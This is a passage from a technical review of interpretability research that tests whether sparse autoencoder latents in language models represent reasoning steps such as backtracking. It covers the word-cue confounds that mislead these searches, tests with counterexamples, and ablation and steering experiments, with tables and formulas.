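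The base model is a stricter comparison because it can already recognize phrases. The team would run the same traces through both models. Galichin and colleagues made a similar comparison, but of dictionary directions instead of search scores, and hardly any of the 46 verified latents appeared without the reasoning model. A candidate found only in the reasoning model may still reflect just a learned habit of writing "wait". Finding a candidate in the base model as well doesn't rule it out as a reasoning feature, since the hybrid experiments described earlier suggest that some base models can already carry out many reasoning steps and mainly learn when to use them.

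The random-weights null becomes more useful if the team compares only the 600 sentences that contain "wait", where a latent for that word has no correlation with backtracking. The version of the candidate that responds to backtracking has a correlation of 0.43 in these sentences, while the highest correlation among 65,536 unrelated latents would be about 0.18 by chance. A random network could still exceed that chance level by picking up on other words, such as "wrong" or "instead". To rule those out, the team needs sentences whose wording it controls.

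## Testing candidates with counterexamples in new text

A team can control the wording of its test sentences only by writing them itself or having a language model write them. It can then reword a sentence without changing the reasoning, or remove the reasoning while keeping the wording, and see which change alters the candidate's activation. Ma and colleagues ran a large study of this kind and accepted no latents. Most of their rejections look right, but their procedure would probably have rejected some sound latents too.

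### Why more traces from the same source don't help

A confirmation set protects a team against luck and against choices made after seeing results, but not against a confounder. In the invented traces, 60% of the backtracking sentences contain "wait", compared with 1.8% of the others. If the same model writes new traces for similar problems, these percentages will be about the same. A latent for "wait" will then again have a correlation of about 0.48 with backtracking, and a larger confirmation set will only make the estimate of that correlation more precise.

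*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for high-reward and low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning, and found that a small subset of the SAE's 16,384 latents separated the two groups well. But 99% of the high-reward solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning block was closed and whether there was a boxed answer reached an AUC of 0.70, and one based on word frequencies reached 0.75 to 0.83. The latents mostly tracked whether a solution was finished. Any random split of these solutions would preserve the difference in boxed answers, so the held-out half would seem to confirm that the latents track good reasoning.

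### Three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues call a latent a "genuine reasoning feature" only if it meets three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity**: it is reliably active in text that involves reasoning, across different domains, and much less active in other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation**: it is not active in other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
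- **Semantic invariance**: its activation stays about the same when someone rewrites the text in different words and keeps the reasoning.

A latent that tracked backtracking perfectly would fail these criteria on specificity, because most reasoning contains no backtracking. A latent could also meet them without playing any part in what the model does.

### Why sparsity favors the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect cues at the top of the ranking. They describe an activation vector from reasoning text as

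$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

Here $v_1$ is the fixed direction of a cue such as "wait", and $g$ is everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next. The term $g$ is assumed to be normally distributed noise spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. All $k$ directions are at right angles to one another.

Suppose an SAE already has one latent for each direction and pays the usual penalty $\lambda$ on total activation. For a coordinate of size $x$, the best activation $z$ minimizes $(x-z)^2 + \lambda|z|$. The solution is to move $x$ toward zero by $\lambda/2$, or to set it to zero if it is smaller than that. The cue therefore loses $\lambda/2$ once and keeps the rest. The varied part consists of $k-1$ coordinates with a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, and when $k$ is large, nearly all of them fall below the cutoff. The theorem limits what survives:

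$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \le b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $u$ is the cutoff divided by the typical size of a coordinate.

For illustration, let $a = b = 1$, so that the cue and the varied part are equally strong, and let $\lambda = 0.2$. The cue then keeps 81% of its squared length, however many other directions there are. The varied part does much worse:

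| Directions in the varied part | Typical coordinate | Squared length kept | Upper bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 42% | over 100% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 15% | 48% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| 900 | 0.03 | 0.04% | 0.3% |

They prove a similar bound for the top-k rule. If the rule keeps 20 of 900 such coordinates, it retains about 16% of the varied part, and the bound is 38%.

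The result depends heavily on the assumption that the varied part is spread evenly. Suppose instead that each piece of reasoning uses four of the 900 directions, with a coordinate of 0.5 in each. The penalty reduces each coordinate to 0.4, which leaves 64% of the squared length. This case is closer to the assumption behind SAEs, that a model uses only a few of its many features at a time. But the latent for each direction would be active in less than 1% of reasoning texts, so a search for reasoning in general would still rank the cue above all of these latents.

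The theorem also doesn't rule out reasoning features. If backtracking had a stable direction, that direction would survive the penalty just as the cue does. The argument, which Ma and colleagues call stylized, explains why a dictionary may represent "wait" better than varied reasoning content.

### Inserting trigger words into ordinary text

The experiments cover 22 configurations. The 14 main ones test seven model layers on two reasoning datasets each, with three layers from Gemma-3-12B, three from Gemma-3-4B and one from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. The DeepSeek experiments use the dictionary that Galichin and colleagues had searched. Six others cover three more models, and the last two repeat one of the main searches with a different search score.

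One reasoning dataset, s1K, has 1,000 difficult mathematics problems with traces by Gemini and DeepSeek-R1. The other, General Inquiry, has about 6,000 questions from many fields. For each configuration, Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 passages from the Pile, cut them all to 64 tokens, and kept the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's $d$. Each latent also needed a $d$ of at least 0.3, an AUC of at least 0.6 and a significant rank test after Bonferroni correction, so chance can't explain the candidates.

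For each candidate, they found the tokens, pairs and triples of tokens that activated it most strongly in the reasoning texts. They then inserted these into passages from the Pile in eight ways. Four used three single tokens, which they put at the start, scattered through the text, substituted for random words or added as a list. The other four used pairs or triples, or kept the tokens that usually come before the trigger. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classed each latent by the largest effect among the eight:

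| Largest effect of insertion | Class |
|---|---|
| $d$ of 0.8 or more, p < 0.01 | Token-driven |
| $d$ from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | Partially token-driven |
| $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | Weakly token-driven |
| Anything less | Context-dependent |

In the main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into the first three classes. The share varied widely by layer: for Gemma-3-12B on s1K, 21 of the 100 candidates were context-dependent at layer 17, 55 at layer 22 and 25 at layer 27. A team that tested only layer 22 would therefore conclude that about half of the candidates respond to inserted words, compared with at least three quarters at either of the other layers.

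The results for the other three models show how much the class boundaries matter. The table gives the average $d$ in the search, the average largest $d$ after insertion, and the number of latents by effect size.

| Model and dataset | $d$, search | $d$, insertion | Large | Medium | Small | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, s1K | 0.85 | 0.91 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, General Inquiry | 1.02 | 0.61 | 26 | 17 | 24 | 33 |
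| Gemma-2-9B, s1K | 0.71 | 0.29 | 6 | 7 | 23 | 42 |
| Gemma-2-9B, General Inquiry | 0.76 | 0.29 | 6 | 4 | 33 | 57 |
| Gemma-2-2B, s1K | 0.64 | 0.28 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-2B, General Inquiry | 0.60 | 0.21 | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

(Only 78 latents qualified for Gemma-2-9B on s1K.)

In the last row, 43% of the candidates respond to inserted tokens, though the effect is small for all but eight of them. A $d$ of 0.2 means that an altered passage has a higher activation than an unaltered one about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For Llama on s1K, a few inserted words reproduce the whole difference between reasoning text and web text. For the Gemma-2 models, they reproduce a third to a half of it, so something else in the reasoning texts must account for the rest.

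Chance produces few false positives here, even though the test takes the largest of eight effects. With 500 passages in each group, $d$ has a standard error of about 0.063, so a threshold of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero. Over eight attempts, fewer than one in 100 unresponsive latents would pass it by chance.

A more serious problem is that the study reports no control with random tokens, or with tokens that activate some other latent. Putting three stray words at the start of a passage also makes it ungrammatical, and some latents may respond to the broken grammar. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on s1K, insertion at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of the latents. Running the same eight methods with random tokens would show how much of the effect comes from the particular words.

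Ma and colleagues also report that insertion raised activations at this layer to the level of real reasoning text. The average over latents rose from 417 to 550, compared with 558 for reasoning text, but a few latents with huge activations dominate this average. The median rose only about a third of the way, from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text.

The insertion test also has the opposite weakness of missing some latents that respond to words. Two latents classed as context-dependent actually detected the phrase "First, I need to", which is longer than the triples that Ma and colleagues inserted. "Context-dependent" therefore means that inserting a few tokens was not enough to activate a latent, though a longer phrase might be.

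### Having a language model look for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues tested the context-dependent latents further, taking a random 20 where a configuration had more. For each latent, the language model Gemini 3 Pro received the tokens and reasoning texts that activated it most strongly, and proposed what the latent might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of text:

- five texts without reasoning that fit the proposed pattern, as possible false positives;
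- five texts that kept the reasoning of strongly activating samples but avoided the pattern, as possible false negatives.

The researchers ran these texts through the model that contained the latent. A false positive counted if the latent's activation exceeded half of its highest value in the reasoning texts, and a false negative counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that value. Gemini revised its proposal until it had at least three valid counterexamples of each kind or had completed ten rounds. It then gave a verdict on whether the latent was a genuine reasoning feature.

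It classified none of the 248 latents from the main configurations as genuine, and none of another 117 from the three other models. Its confidence was high for 100 of those 117.

Most of these verdicts are plausible given the published examples, which cover 20 latents from Gemma-3-4B. One latent for "First, I need to" had an activation of about 677 both in text that planned out a calculation and in text where the speaker needed to wipe a table. It stopped activating when a problem about marbles was rewritten to keep the addition but drop the phrase. Another latent activated on nouns such as "process", "topic" and "question", including in a passage about an editor marking up a badly written paragraph.

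Other examples are less convincing. One of the texts "without reasoning" describes someone assembling a bookshelf who looks for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom. That is practical reasoning, and Ma and colleagues include deliberative planning in their definition. In another example, the original text is a plan for answering a question about the ethics of AI. The rewrite keeps the topic but drops the planning, and simply states that the risks are greatest during data collection. A latent that tracked planning should be active in the bookshelf text and inactive in the rewrite, yet both responses would count against it under the procedure.

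### Could a sound latent have passed?

The search stops and the latent fails once Gemini has found three counterexamples of each kind, so even a good latent is likely to fail. Suppose a latent responds wrongly to 10% of the texts of each kind. Gemini can write 50 of each over ten rounds. If the errors are independent, the latent will fail 79% of the time.

In practice, the searches were much shorter. Ma and colleagues report search lengths for 153 latents, 75% of which needed no more than two rounds. A latent that responded wrongly to 10% of the texts would fail that quickly less than 1% of the time. Most of the rejected latents must therefore have responded wrongly to a large share of Gemini's texts. The search lengths are better evidence than the count of zero, though the error rates themselves would have been better still.

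Three of the 153 searches used all ten rounds, presumably because Gemini couldn't find enough counterexamples, but it still classified none of those latents as genuine. Gemini had also generated the explanation, written the tests and labeled which texts contained reasoning, so its classification was not independent. The activation thresholds limit this circularity because they, rather than Gemini, determined whether a latent was active. Ma and colleagues also reviewed the counterexamples by hand, but the bookshelf text passed that review.

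The study reports no positive control, such as a latent already known to be sound, or an artificial one, put through the same procedure. Without one, zero out of 248 could mean either that none of the candidates were reasoning features or that no latent could pass the test. As a control, the team could train a small classifier to recognize backtracking in many wordings and treat its output as a latent's activation. It could also test latents for simpler concepts, such as chess or the weather, with criteria adapted to each.

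Ordinary latents would probably do poorly as well. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used language models to write texts similar to those that activate a latent, then tested whether the latent activated on the new texts. Many latents with clear interpretations often did not, although human evaluators confirmed that the texts were similar. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries. If a latent stops activating after a rewrite, the cause may therefore be a general weakness of SAE latents rather than that latent's dependence on wording.

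The version of the invented candidate that responds to backtracking never depends on "wait", but it misses 70% of backtracking sentences. It will miss about the same share of rewritten ones if its activity in one wording barely predicts its activity in another, so Gemini would usually find its three false negatives in the first round. If the team starts from the sentences with the highest activation, as Ma and colleagues did, activation will also tend to fall after any rewrite, because the team chose those sentences for their high activation.

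The short texts also limit the conclusions. Sixty-four tokens are about three sentences, enough for a single step, such as noticing that nobody can receive half a candy, but rarely for a failed attempt and a return to an earlier idea. At a rate of two backtracking sentences per 100, a random three-sentence excerpt has about a 6% chance of containing one. If the cut kept the beginning of each text, as truncation usually does, the s1K samples would be mostly openings, where models restate the problem and announce a plan. The reported confounds, which include "Alright, so", "We are given" and "The problem asks", fit this. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about latents for announcing a plan than about latents for backtracking or checking.

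The comparison with the Pile may also select the wrong latents. Ma and colleagues note that some Pile passages contain implicit reasoning. A latent that responded to reasoning in any style would be active in those passages, which would lower its $d$ relative to that of a latent for the style of written-out reasoning. Their conclusion is therefore about latents chosen by this kind of contrast, and they say that other representations of reasoning may exist.

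### When responding to "wait" may be part of the reasoning

Even if a test shows that inserting a word is enough to activate a latent, the latent may still play a part in backtracking. Once a model has written "Wait", everything it writes afterwards can depend on that word, and a latent that activates on it could be part of how the word affects the later text.

Ma and colleagues mention earlier work in which replacing the end of a model's reasoning with "wait" raised its accuracy on competition problems. They take this as a warning that words can improve results without engaging any deeper reasoning mechanism. But we would expect the same result if writing "wait" were one way the model gets itself to reconsider.

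*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* offers some support for the second reading. Just after a model proposed an answer, adding or subtracting a direction associated with its confidence changed the probability that the next token would be a word such as "wait" or "but". Such words therefore seem to depend on an internal state relevant to the decision to reconsider.

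Latents tied to keywords can also help control a model. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) first discards over 99% of latents by keeping only those that promote the keywords of a reasoning strategy, then ranks the remaining latents by how well they control the model. Using these latents to redirect the model from wrong paths raised accuracy by 7 points.

Models may also represent backtracking more abstractly. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, a direction from an early layer of the base model made the reasoning model backtrack, although the direction did not directly favor words like "wait". Directions from later layers did favor such words, but worked less well. None of these directions is an SAE latent, so the result doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues, but it suggests that a better search could find a more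 abstract representation of backtracking.

Ma and colleagues tested the role of their candidates with a small steering experiment. They took the three highest-ranked latents at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B and added each latent's direction at twice its maximum activation.

| Steered latent | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
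| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract describes the result as "minimal changes", which fits only the last row. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would give 25%. A model that scores 13.6% probably often fails to give a usable answer, which suggests that such strong steering damaged its output in general. The test neither supports nor undermines the claim that these latents are unimportant for reasoning.

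### Reasoning that is spread over many latents

Reasoning may not be located in single latents, which Ma and colleagues accept as a limitation of their study. Their theory even suggests this, because a varied part of reasoning that spreads over hundreds of directions would leave at most weak traces in many latents.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on a Sudoku-solving network, which is not a language model, and looked for latents that track violations of a single rule, such as a repeated digit in a row. No latent's strongest correlation with a rule violation was more than twice its next strongest, and for most of the leading latents the two were within 30% of each other. The labels may partly explain this, because a wrong digit often breaks several rules at once.

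The step-level SAE results in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* fit more directly with the theory that stable latents carry style and varied ones carry content. Changing the latents that different steps shared altered word choice and sentence structure, while exchanging the latents unique to a step altered the order of operations or the approach. However, these results come from a handful of selected examples.

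Researchers can also test latents in groups. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) ablates sets of latents that are active when a model predicts an answer. Such a set might merely contain the latents for the answer letters A to D, so the researchers identified those latents by running each letter through the model alone, and concluded that they did not explain the ablation's effect.

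If reasoning is spread over 50 latents, it is still wrong to call one of them "the backtracking latent", but a team could next test a weighted sum of several latents. The team would fit the weights on its search set, freeze them and test the sum on the same counterexamples as a single latent. These tests are still needed because a sum can also respond to cues instead of reasoning, and with more latents it can combine more cues.

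### Paraphrases, matched cues and new datasets

Each kind of new text breaks a different link that a random split leaves intact.

A paraphrase keeps the reasoning and changes the words, so it tests whether the latent depends on particular words. Suppose the invented team rewrites 100 backtracking sentences without "wait". Its candidate will be active in none of them if it responds to the word, and in about 30 if it responds to backtracking. The team should also rewrite 100 sentences that don't backtrack, again without "wait". A latent that responds to backtracking would be active in about one of these. Comparing the two rates is fairer than collecting counterexamples, because a latent that often misses backtracking can still pass. Someone has to check that the first 100 rewrites still backtrack.

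Cue-matched text keeps the words and removes the reasoning. The team can write sentences in sets of four that differ as little as possible:

| | With "wait" | Without "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracks | "Wait, substitution fails, so I'll factor instead." | "Substitution fails, so I'll factor instead." |
| Doesn't backtrack | "Wait, substitution works, so I'll factor next." | "Substitution works, so I'll factor next." |

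Topic, length and position are now nearly the same in all four, which isn't possible with natural sentences. But a latent for the word "fails" or "instead" would still pass, so the team needs many sets with different wording. The team can also put the same sentence after two different beginnings. In "I'll use the cosine rule", the writer abandons a method if the sine rule has just failed, but only states a plan if the sentence follows the list of given sides.

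In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two types of SAE trained on single tokens with three types trained on the average activation of a longer stretch of text, which they call a chunk. All had 65,536 latents and used Qwen3.5-9B-Base. A language model wrote 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. For each SAE and kind of reasoning, they chose one latent using 400 of the passages and set its threshold so that it was active in at most 5% of ordinary documents. Keeping both fixed, they then tested the latent on the other 100 passages, on rewrites without the cues, and on texts that kept the cues but dropped the reasoning.

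On the 100 original passages, one of the two token-level SAEs performed best, so a plain held-out test would have led to choosing it. On the rewrites, each token-level SAE detected less than 5% of the backtracking passages, no better than its allowed false-positive rate on ordinary text, while one of the chunk-level SAEs detected 66%.

Wang and colleagues also average the recognition rate on the rewrites and the rejection rate on the cue-only texts. A latent that is never active would score 50% on this measure. The token-level SAE that did best on the original passages scored 25.9%, so its latents were active, on average, in at least 48% of the cue-only texts. The other token-level SAE scored 46.6%. One chunk-level type, trained with three settings, scored between 59% and 64%.

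The comparison is biased against the token-level SAEs because the cue-only texts had to contain words that activated those SAEs' own latents, and the rewrites had to avoid those words. No texts were tailored in this way to the chunk-level SAEs, whose latents may rely on other cues. A language model also wrote all the texts. Still, the 66% result suggests that a single latent can detect backtracking without its usual words, and that the unit of text used to train an SAE affects what researchers can find.

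Such a latent would probably still fail Ma and colleagues' search for false negatives, since it misses a third of the rewrites.

A new dataset changes many things at once, including cues that nobody thought of. Suppose "wait" is just as common in another model's traces, but only 10% of the sentences containing it backtrack, instead of 40%. The correlation of the "wait" latent would drop from 0.48 to 0.10, while that of a latent that responds to backtracking would stay at 0.33. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) notes that classifiers trained on SAE latents often do poorly on new kinds of data, and attributes part of the problem to shortcuts that SAEs learn when words frequently occur together.

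A new dataset helps only if the cue and the reasoning step are less correlated in it. The team can check this by measuring how well "wait" predicts backtracking in the new traces. Switching to another model's traces may not weaken the correlation, because reasoning models are often trained on one another's output and may use similar phrasing.

Ma and colleagues compared the top 100 latents from s1K with those from General Inquiry at six layers. Between 11 and 32 latents were on both lists. That overlap is low for latents meant to represent reasoning in general, although far more than the 0.6 expected if the lists were random draws from 16,384 latents. A cutoff at rank 100 exaggerates the disagreement, since a latent ranked 90th on one dataset and 110th on the other doesn't count as shared. Reporting how candidates from one dataset score on the other would be more informative.

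Even the shared latents that reached the counterexample search responded to mathematical notation, formal transitions and phrases about the writer's own thinking, rather than to reasoning. All three occur in both datasets.

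## Testing candidates by intervening on the model

A latent could activate on backtracking, however it is worded, without helping to cause it. The tests so far only observe which latents are active. To learn whether the model uses a candidate, the team has to change the candidate's contribution and check whether the model's reasoning changes.

### Ablation and steering

Let $d_i$ be the direction of latent $i$ and $f_i(x_t)$ its activation at token $t$. Ablation removes the latent's contribution from the model's activations:

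$$x_t' = x_t - f_i(x_t)\,d_i.$$

A variant called mean ablation sets the activation to a typical value instead of zero. Steering adds the direction with a chosen strength $\varepsilon$, whether or not the latent is active:

$$x_t' = x_t + \varepsilon\,d_i.$$

Ablation tests whether the model's backtracking depends on the latent. If the model backtracks less often without it, the latent contributed to at least some of the backtracking. The invented candidate is inactive in 70% of backtracking sentences, so ablating it could directly prevent at most 30% of them. A latent that activates only after the model has written "Wait" can't have caused that word, though it may affect what the model does next.

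Steering tests whether adding the latent is enough to produce the reasoning step. If the steered model writes "Wait, let me check" and then continues with the same method, the latent has produced only the vocabulary of backtracking. Steering can also succeed with a latent that the model rarely uses, because the added activation may be much larger than any that occurs naturally.

Subtracting just one latent's contribution leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation. Some studies instead replace the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out the ablated latents. With the dictionary that Galichin and colleagues searched, this would also delete the 16% of the variance the SAE doesn't capture, and the resulting damage could look like an effect of the ablation.

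### Why correlations don't determine the effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that a latent closely associated with an output doesn't necessarily change that output, so a close association is not a reason to skip the intervention.

Suppose we have seen a model's activations and outputs for only two texts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Let $F$ be the function that turns activations into the output, and let $v$ be a direction at right angles to $x_1 - x_2$. For any number $t$, the function

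$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,v^\top (x - x_1)$$

gives the same outputs as $F$ for both texts. But steering along $v$ has a different effect under each $F_t$, and by choosing $t$ we can make that effect anything we like. No correlation, rank test or regression on the two texts can tell these functions apart.

The same holds for any number of texts if the intervention's average change lies partly outside the directions in which the observed activations vary. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups with the same answer and length. Each group had at most 11 prompts, so its activations varied in at most ten directions, and typically over 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside them. Larger samples help, but 20,000 sentences can vary in at most 19,999 directions, while a single 20-token sentence has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 activation values.

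Anyone with access to the model can avoid the problem by computing the gradient $\nabla F$, which gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each activation value. Let $H$ be the activations and $\Delta(H)$ the change that the intervention makes to them. The intervention attribution is

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big],$$

the average effect of the intervention if the output responded in a straight line. It takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

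Guo and colleagues compare $A$ with the prediction $P$ of a linear probe, here a regression of the output on a latent's score. Let $\bar u$ be the average edit and $\gamma$ the average gradient. Let $v$ now be the change in all activations that usually accompanies the change in the latent's score. The gap between the two predictions has three parts:

$$P - A = \underbrace{(P - v^\top\gamma)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(v-\bar u)^\top\gamma}_{\text{omitted variables}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta-\bar u)^\top(\nabla F-\gamma)\big]}_{\text{edit–gradient covariance}}.$$

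- The Stein residual arises because the output may respond along a curve. The slope of a line through widely spaced observations can differ from the slope at each of them.
- The omitted-variable term arises because activations that vary together in ordinary text don't move together when someone edits only one of them.
- The covariance term arises when the edit is larger in texts where the model is more sensitive to it. It is zero for steering, which makes the same edit everywhere, but often not for ablation.

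The paper has a small example for each term. The table adds the actual average effect of each intervention.

| Main term | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe | Gradient | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variables | $(X, X)$ | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance | 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

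In the second row, which is the most relevant to a feature search, two coordinates are always equal, but the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate therefore predicts the output perfectly, even though changing that coordinate does not affect the output. A "wait" latent could be related in the same way to the latent that actually makes the model reconsider.

In the third row, however, the probe is right and the gradient is wrong by a factor of two. The gradient approximates the effect of small edits, and setting an activation to zero may not be a small edit.

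### Predictions and real effects in four models

Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model. They ablated one latent at a time, measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer, and compared it with both predictions.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with real effect, gradient | Correlation with real effect, probe |
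|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe's sign agreement is below 50% because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe used only the last token of the prompt, where many latents are never active, so it often predicted no change. When both methods predicted a clear change, their signs matched for 54% to 85% of the latents, depending on the model. Probes that averaged over all tokens rarely predicted zero, but their sign still differed from the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases. A search with pooled activations is closer to these averaged probes, so its gap is smaller than the one in the table, though still large.

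The gradient's advantage for steering depends on the strength of the push. With very small pushes, the gradient had the correct sign for all 380 latents selected by their probe coefficients, as expected of a gradient. With a push equal to a latent's maximum activation, it had the correct sign for 93% to 98% of latents, compared with 50% to 83% for the probe. At five times the maximum, the gradient was off by more than half its own size for 39% to 74% of latents. Galichin and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both steered at twice the maximum. At that strength, the gradient identified the latent with the largest effect per unit of push in only 10 of 28 cases, compared with about three expected by chance.

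The study also compared rules for choosing latents. For each task, the researchers used each rule to select up to ten latents on one part of the data, then ablated them together on the rest. The table shows, in standard deviations of the log-probability, how much larger the effect was for sets chosen by attribution.

| Rule compared with attribution | Average extra effect | Attribution set had the larger effect |
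|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.95 | 28 of 28 cases |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference between class means | 0.72 | 24 of 28 |
| Probe coefficient | 1.06 | 28 of 28 |
| FDFI, a measure of feature importance | 0.49 | 23 of 28 |

Much of the average comes from Gemma-2-9B, where the advantage over correlation was 2.03, compared with 0.19 to 0.40 in the other models. The advantage over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks, since its interval includes zero when the tasks are resampled. The researchers also designed this comparison after seeing their main results. Still, 28 wins out of 28 against correlation is a good reason not to choose latents for an intervention by correlation alone.

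It is less clear how much of this carries over to reasoning. Most of the eleven tasks are recall tasks (such as capitals and birthplaces), word tasks (antonyms and last letters) or in-context tasks (such as completing a pattern), and the rest are two-digit addition and subtraction. The answers are a few tokens at most, and the model writes no reasoning trace. In a trace of thousands of tokens, a small change early on can alter everything that follows, and the gradient for one answer doesn't capture this.

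*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the gradient approach to whole traces. The method takes the gradient of each written token's log-probability, weights it by an estimate of how much that token helped the final outcome, and sums the results. The paper reports that scaling up the highest-scoring neurons or latents can improve reasoning performance. However, if the outcome is a correct answer, a high score doesn't link a latent to any particular step, such as backtracking.

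### Signals that can be read but not used

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* ablated SAE latents in small networks that solve puzzles without writing any text, removing either the 50 latents with the highest activations or 50 random ones. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Task and measure | Top 50 | Random 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Mazes, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
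| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles), correct colors | +1.27 | +1.28 |

None of the differences is significant. In a Sudoku network that the researchers trained with a more complete form of backpropagation, the two ablations lowered performance by 29.64 and 29.63 points. They conclude that the computation is spread across the network's state.

The experiment doesn't establish this, though it may be true. The researchers ranked latents by activation rather than by any relation to a reasoning step, so the top 50 weren't selected as candidate reasoning features. They also fed the SAE's reconstruction to the rest of the network and compared the result with that of the unaltered network. Both columns therefore include the reconstruction error, which alone might explain why they are nearly equal. Running the reconstruction with every latent left in would show whether it does.

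Their tests of probe directions avoid this problem. Linear probes detected broken Sudoku rules with about 88% accuracy, but removing the probes' directions affected the solutions no more than removing random directions.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar gap in language models. A linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-3B predicted whether a reasoning trace would end in a wrong answer with an AUC of 0.95. Even after the first step it reached 0.79, while a classifier that saw only the text of that step reached 0.59. The researchers then tried to use this signal in four ways:

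- They subtracted the probe's direction during generation. Accuracy rose by at most 4 points and fell by 6 in the smaller of two models at the highest strength.
- They generated 12 answers and kept the one with the lowest error score. The 3B model got 62% right this way, compared with 75% for a majority vote.
- They asked the model to revise its answers. Revising every answer cost 3 points, and revising only the wrong ones gained 1.
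- They copied activations from correct traces into new attempts, which is called activation patching. An equal blend of the two sets of activations reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal. The interventions did fail, but there are other possible explanations. Between correct and wrong traces for the same problem, Cohen's $d$ for the 3B model was only 0.55, or an AUC of about 0.65. Much of the 0.95 may therefore reflect problem difficulty, in which case removing the signal wouldn't make the problems easier to solve.

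The drop to zero shows that blending damaged the model, so it is not evidence about the error signal. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The published percentages fit a sample of 15 problems. If that was the sample size, the gain was two problems, which is too few to support either conclusion. None of these directions is an SAE latent, but a latent that predicts errors could fail in the same way.

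### Steering that changed how a model reasons

Other interventions have worked. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* tested five reasoning strategies, including backtracking, in Qwen3-8B and the distilled Llama model that Galichin and colleagues searched. The researchers filtered latents by the words they promote, then steered with each remaining latent on 50 partial solutions. They kept the latent that most often increased use of the strategy over the next 512 tokens and tested it on 400 new solutions. Three language models voted on whether the strategy was more frequent with steering than without it.

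| Method | Backtracking, AIME: Llama | Backtracking, AIME: Qwen | All strategies, AIME | All strategies, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the probability of cue words | 30% | 39% | 41% | 49% |
| Insert an instruction | 21% | 12% | 43% | 51% |
| Steer with a contrast vector | 67% | 55% | 62% | 72% |
| Steer with an SAE latent | 69% | 78% | 76% | 87% |

The first row is a useful control because it shows the effect of adding only the vocabulary. For backtracking, the words were "earlier", "previous", "initial" and "back". The latents did much better than this control, and the study concludes that they encode more than keywords.

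However, the main experiments used an SAE on each model's last layer. No later layers process the added direction, so it can only change the probabilities of the next token. The method is therefore also a way of promoting words, with a weight for every word in the vocabulary instead of a short list. Any change in the reasoning has to come from the words the model is pushed to write. Latents from earlier layers of Qwen3-8B, from about layer 20 onward, also worked, and those can affect later computation more directly.

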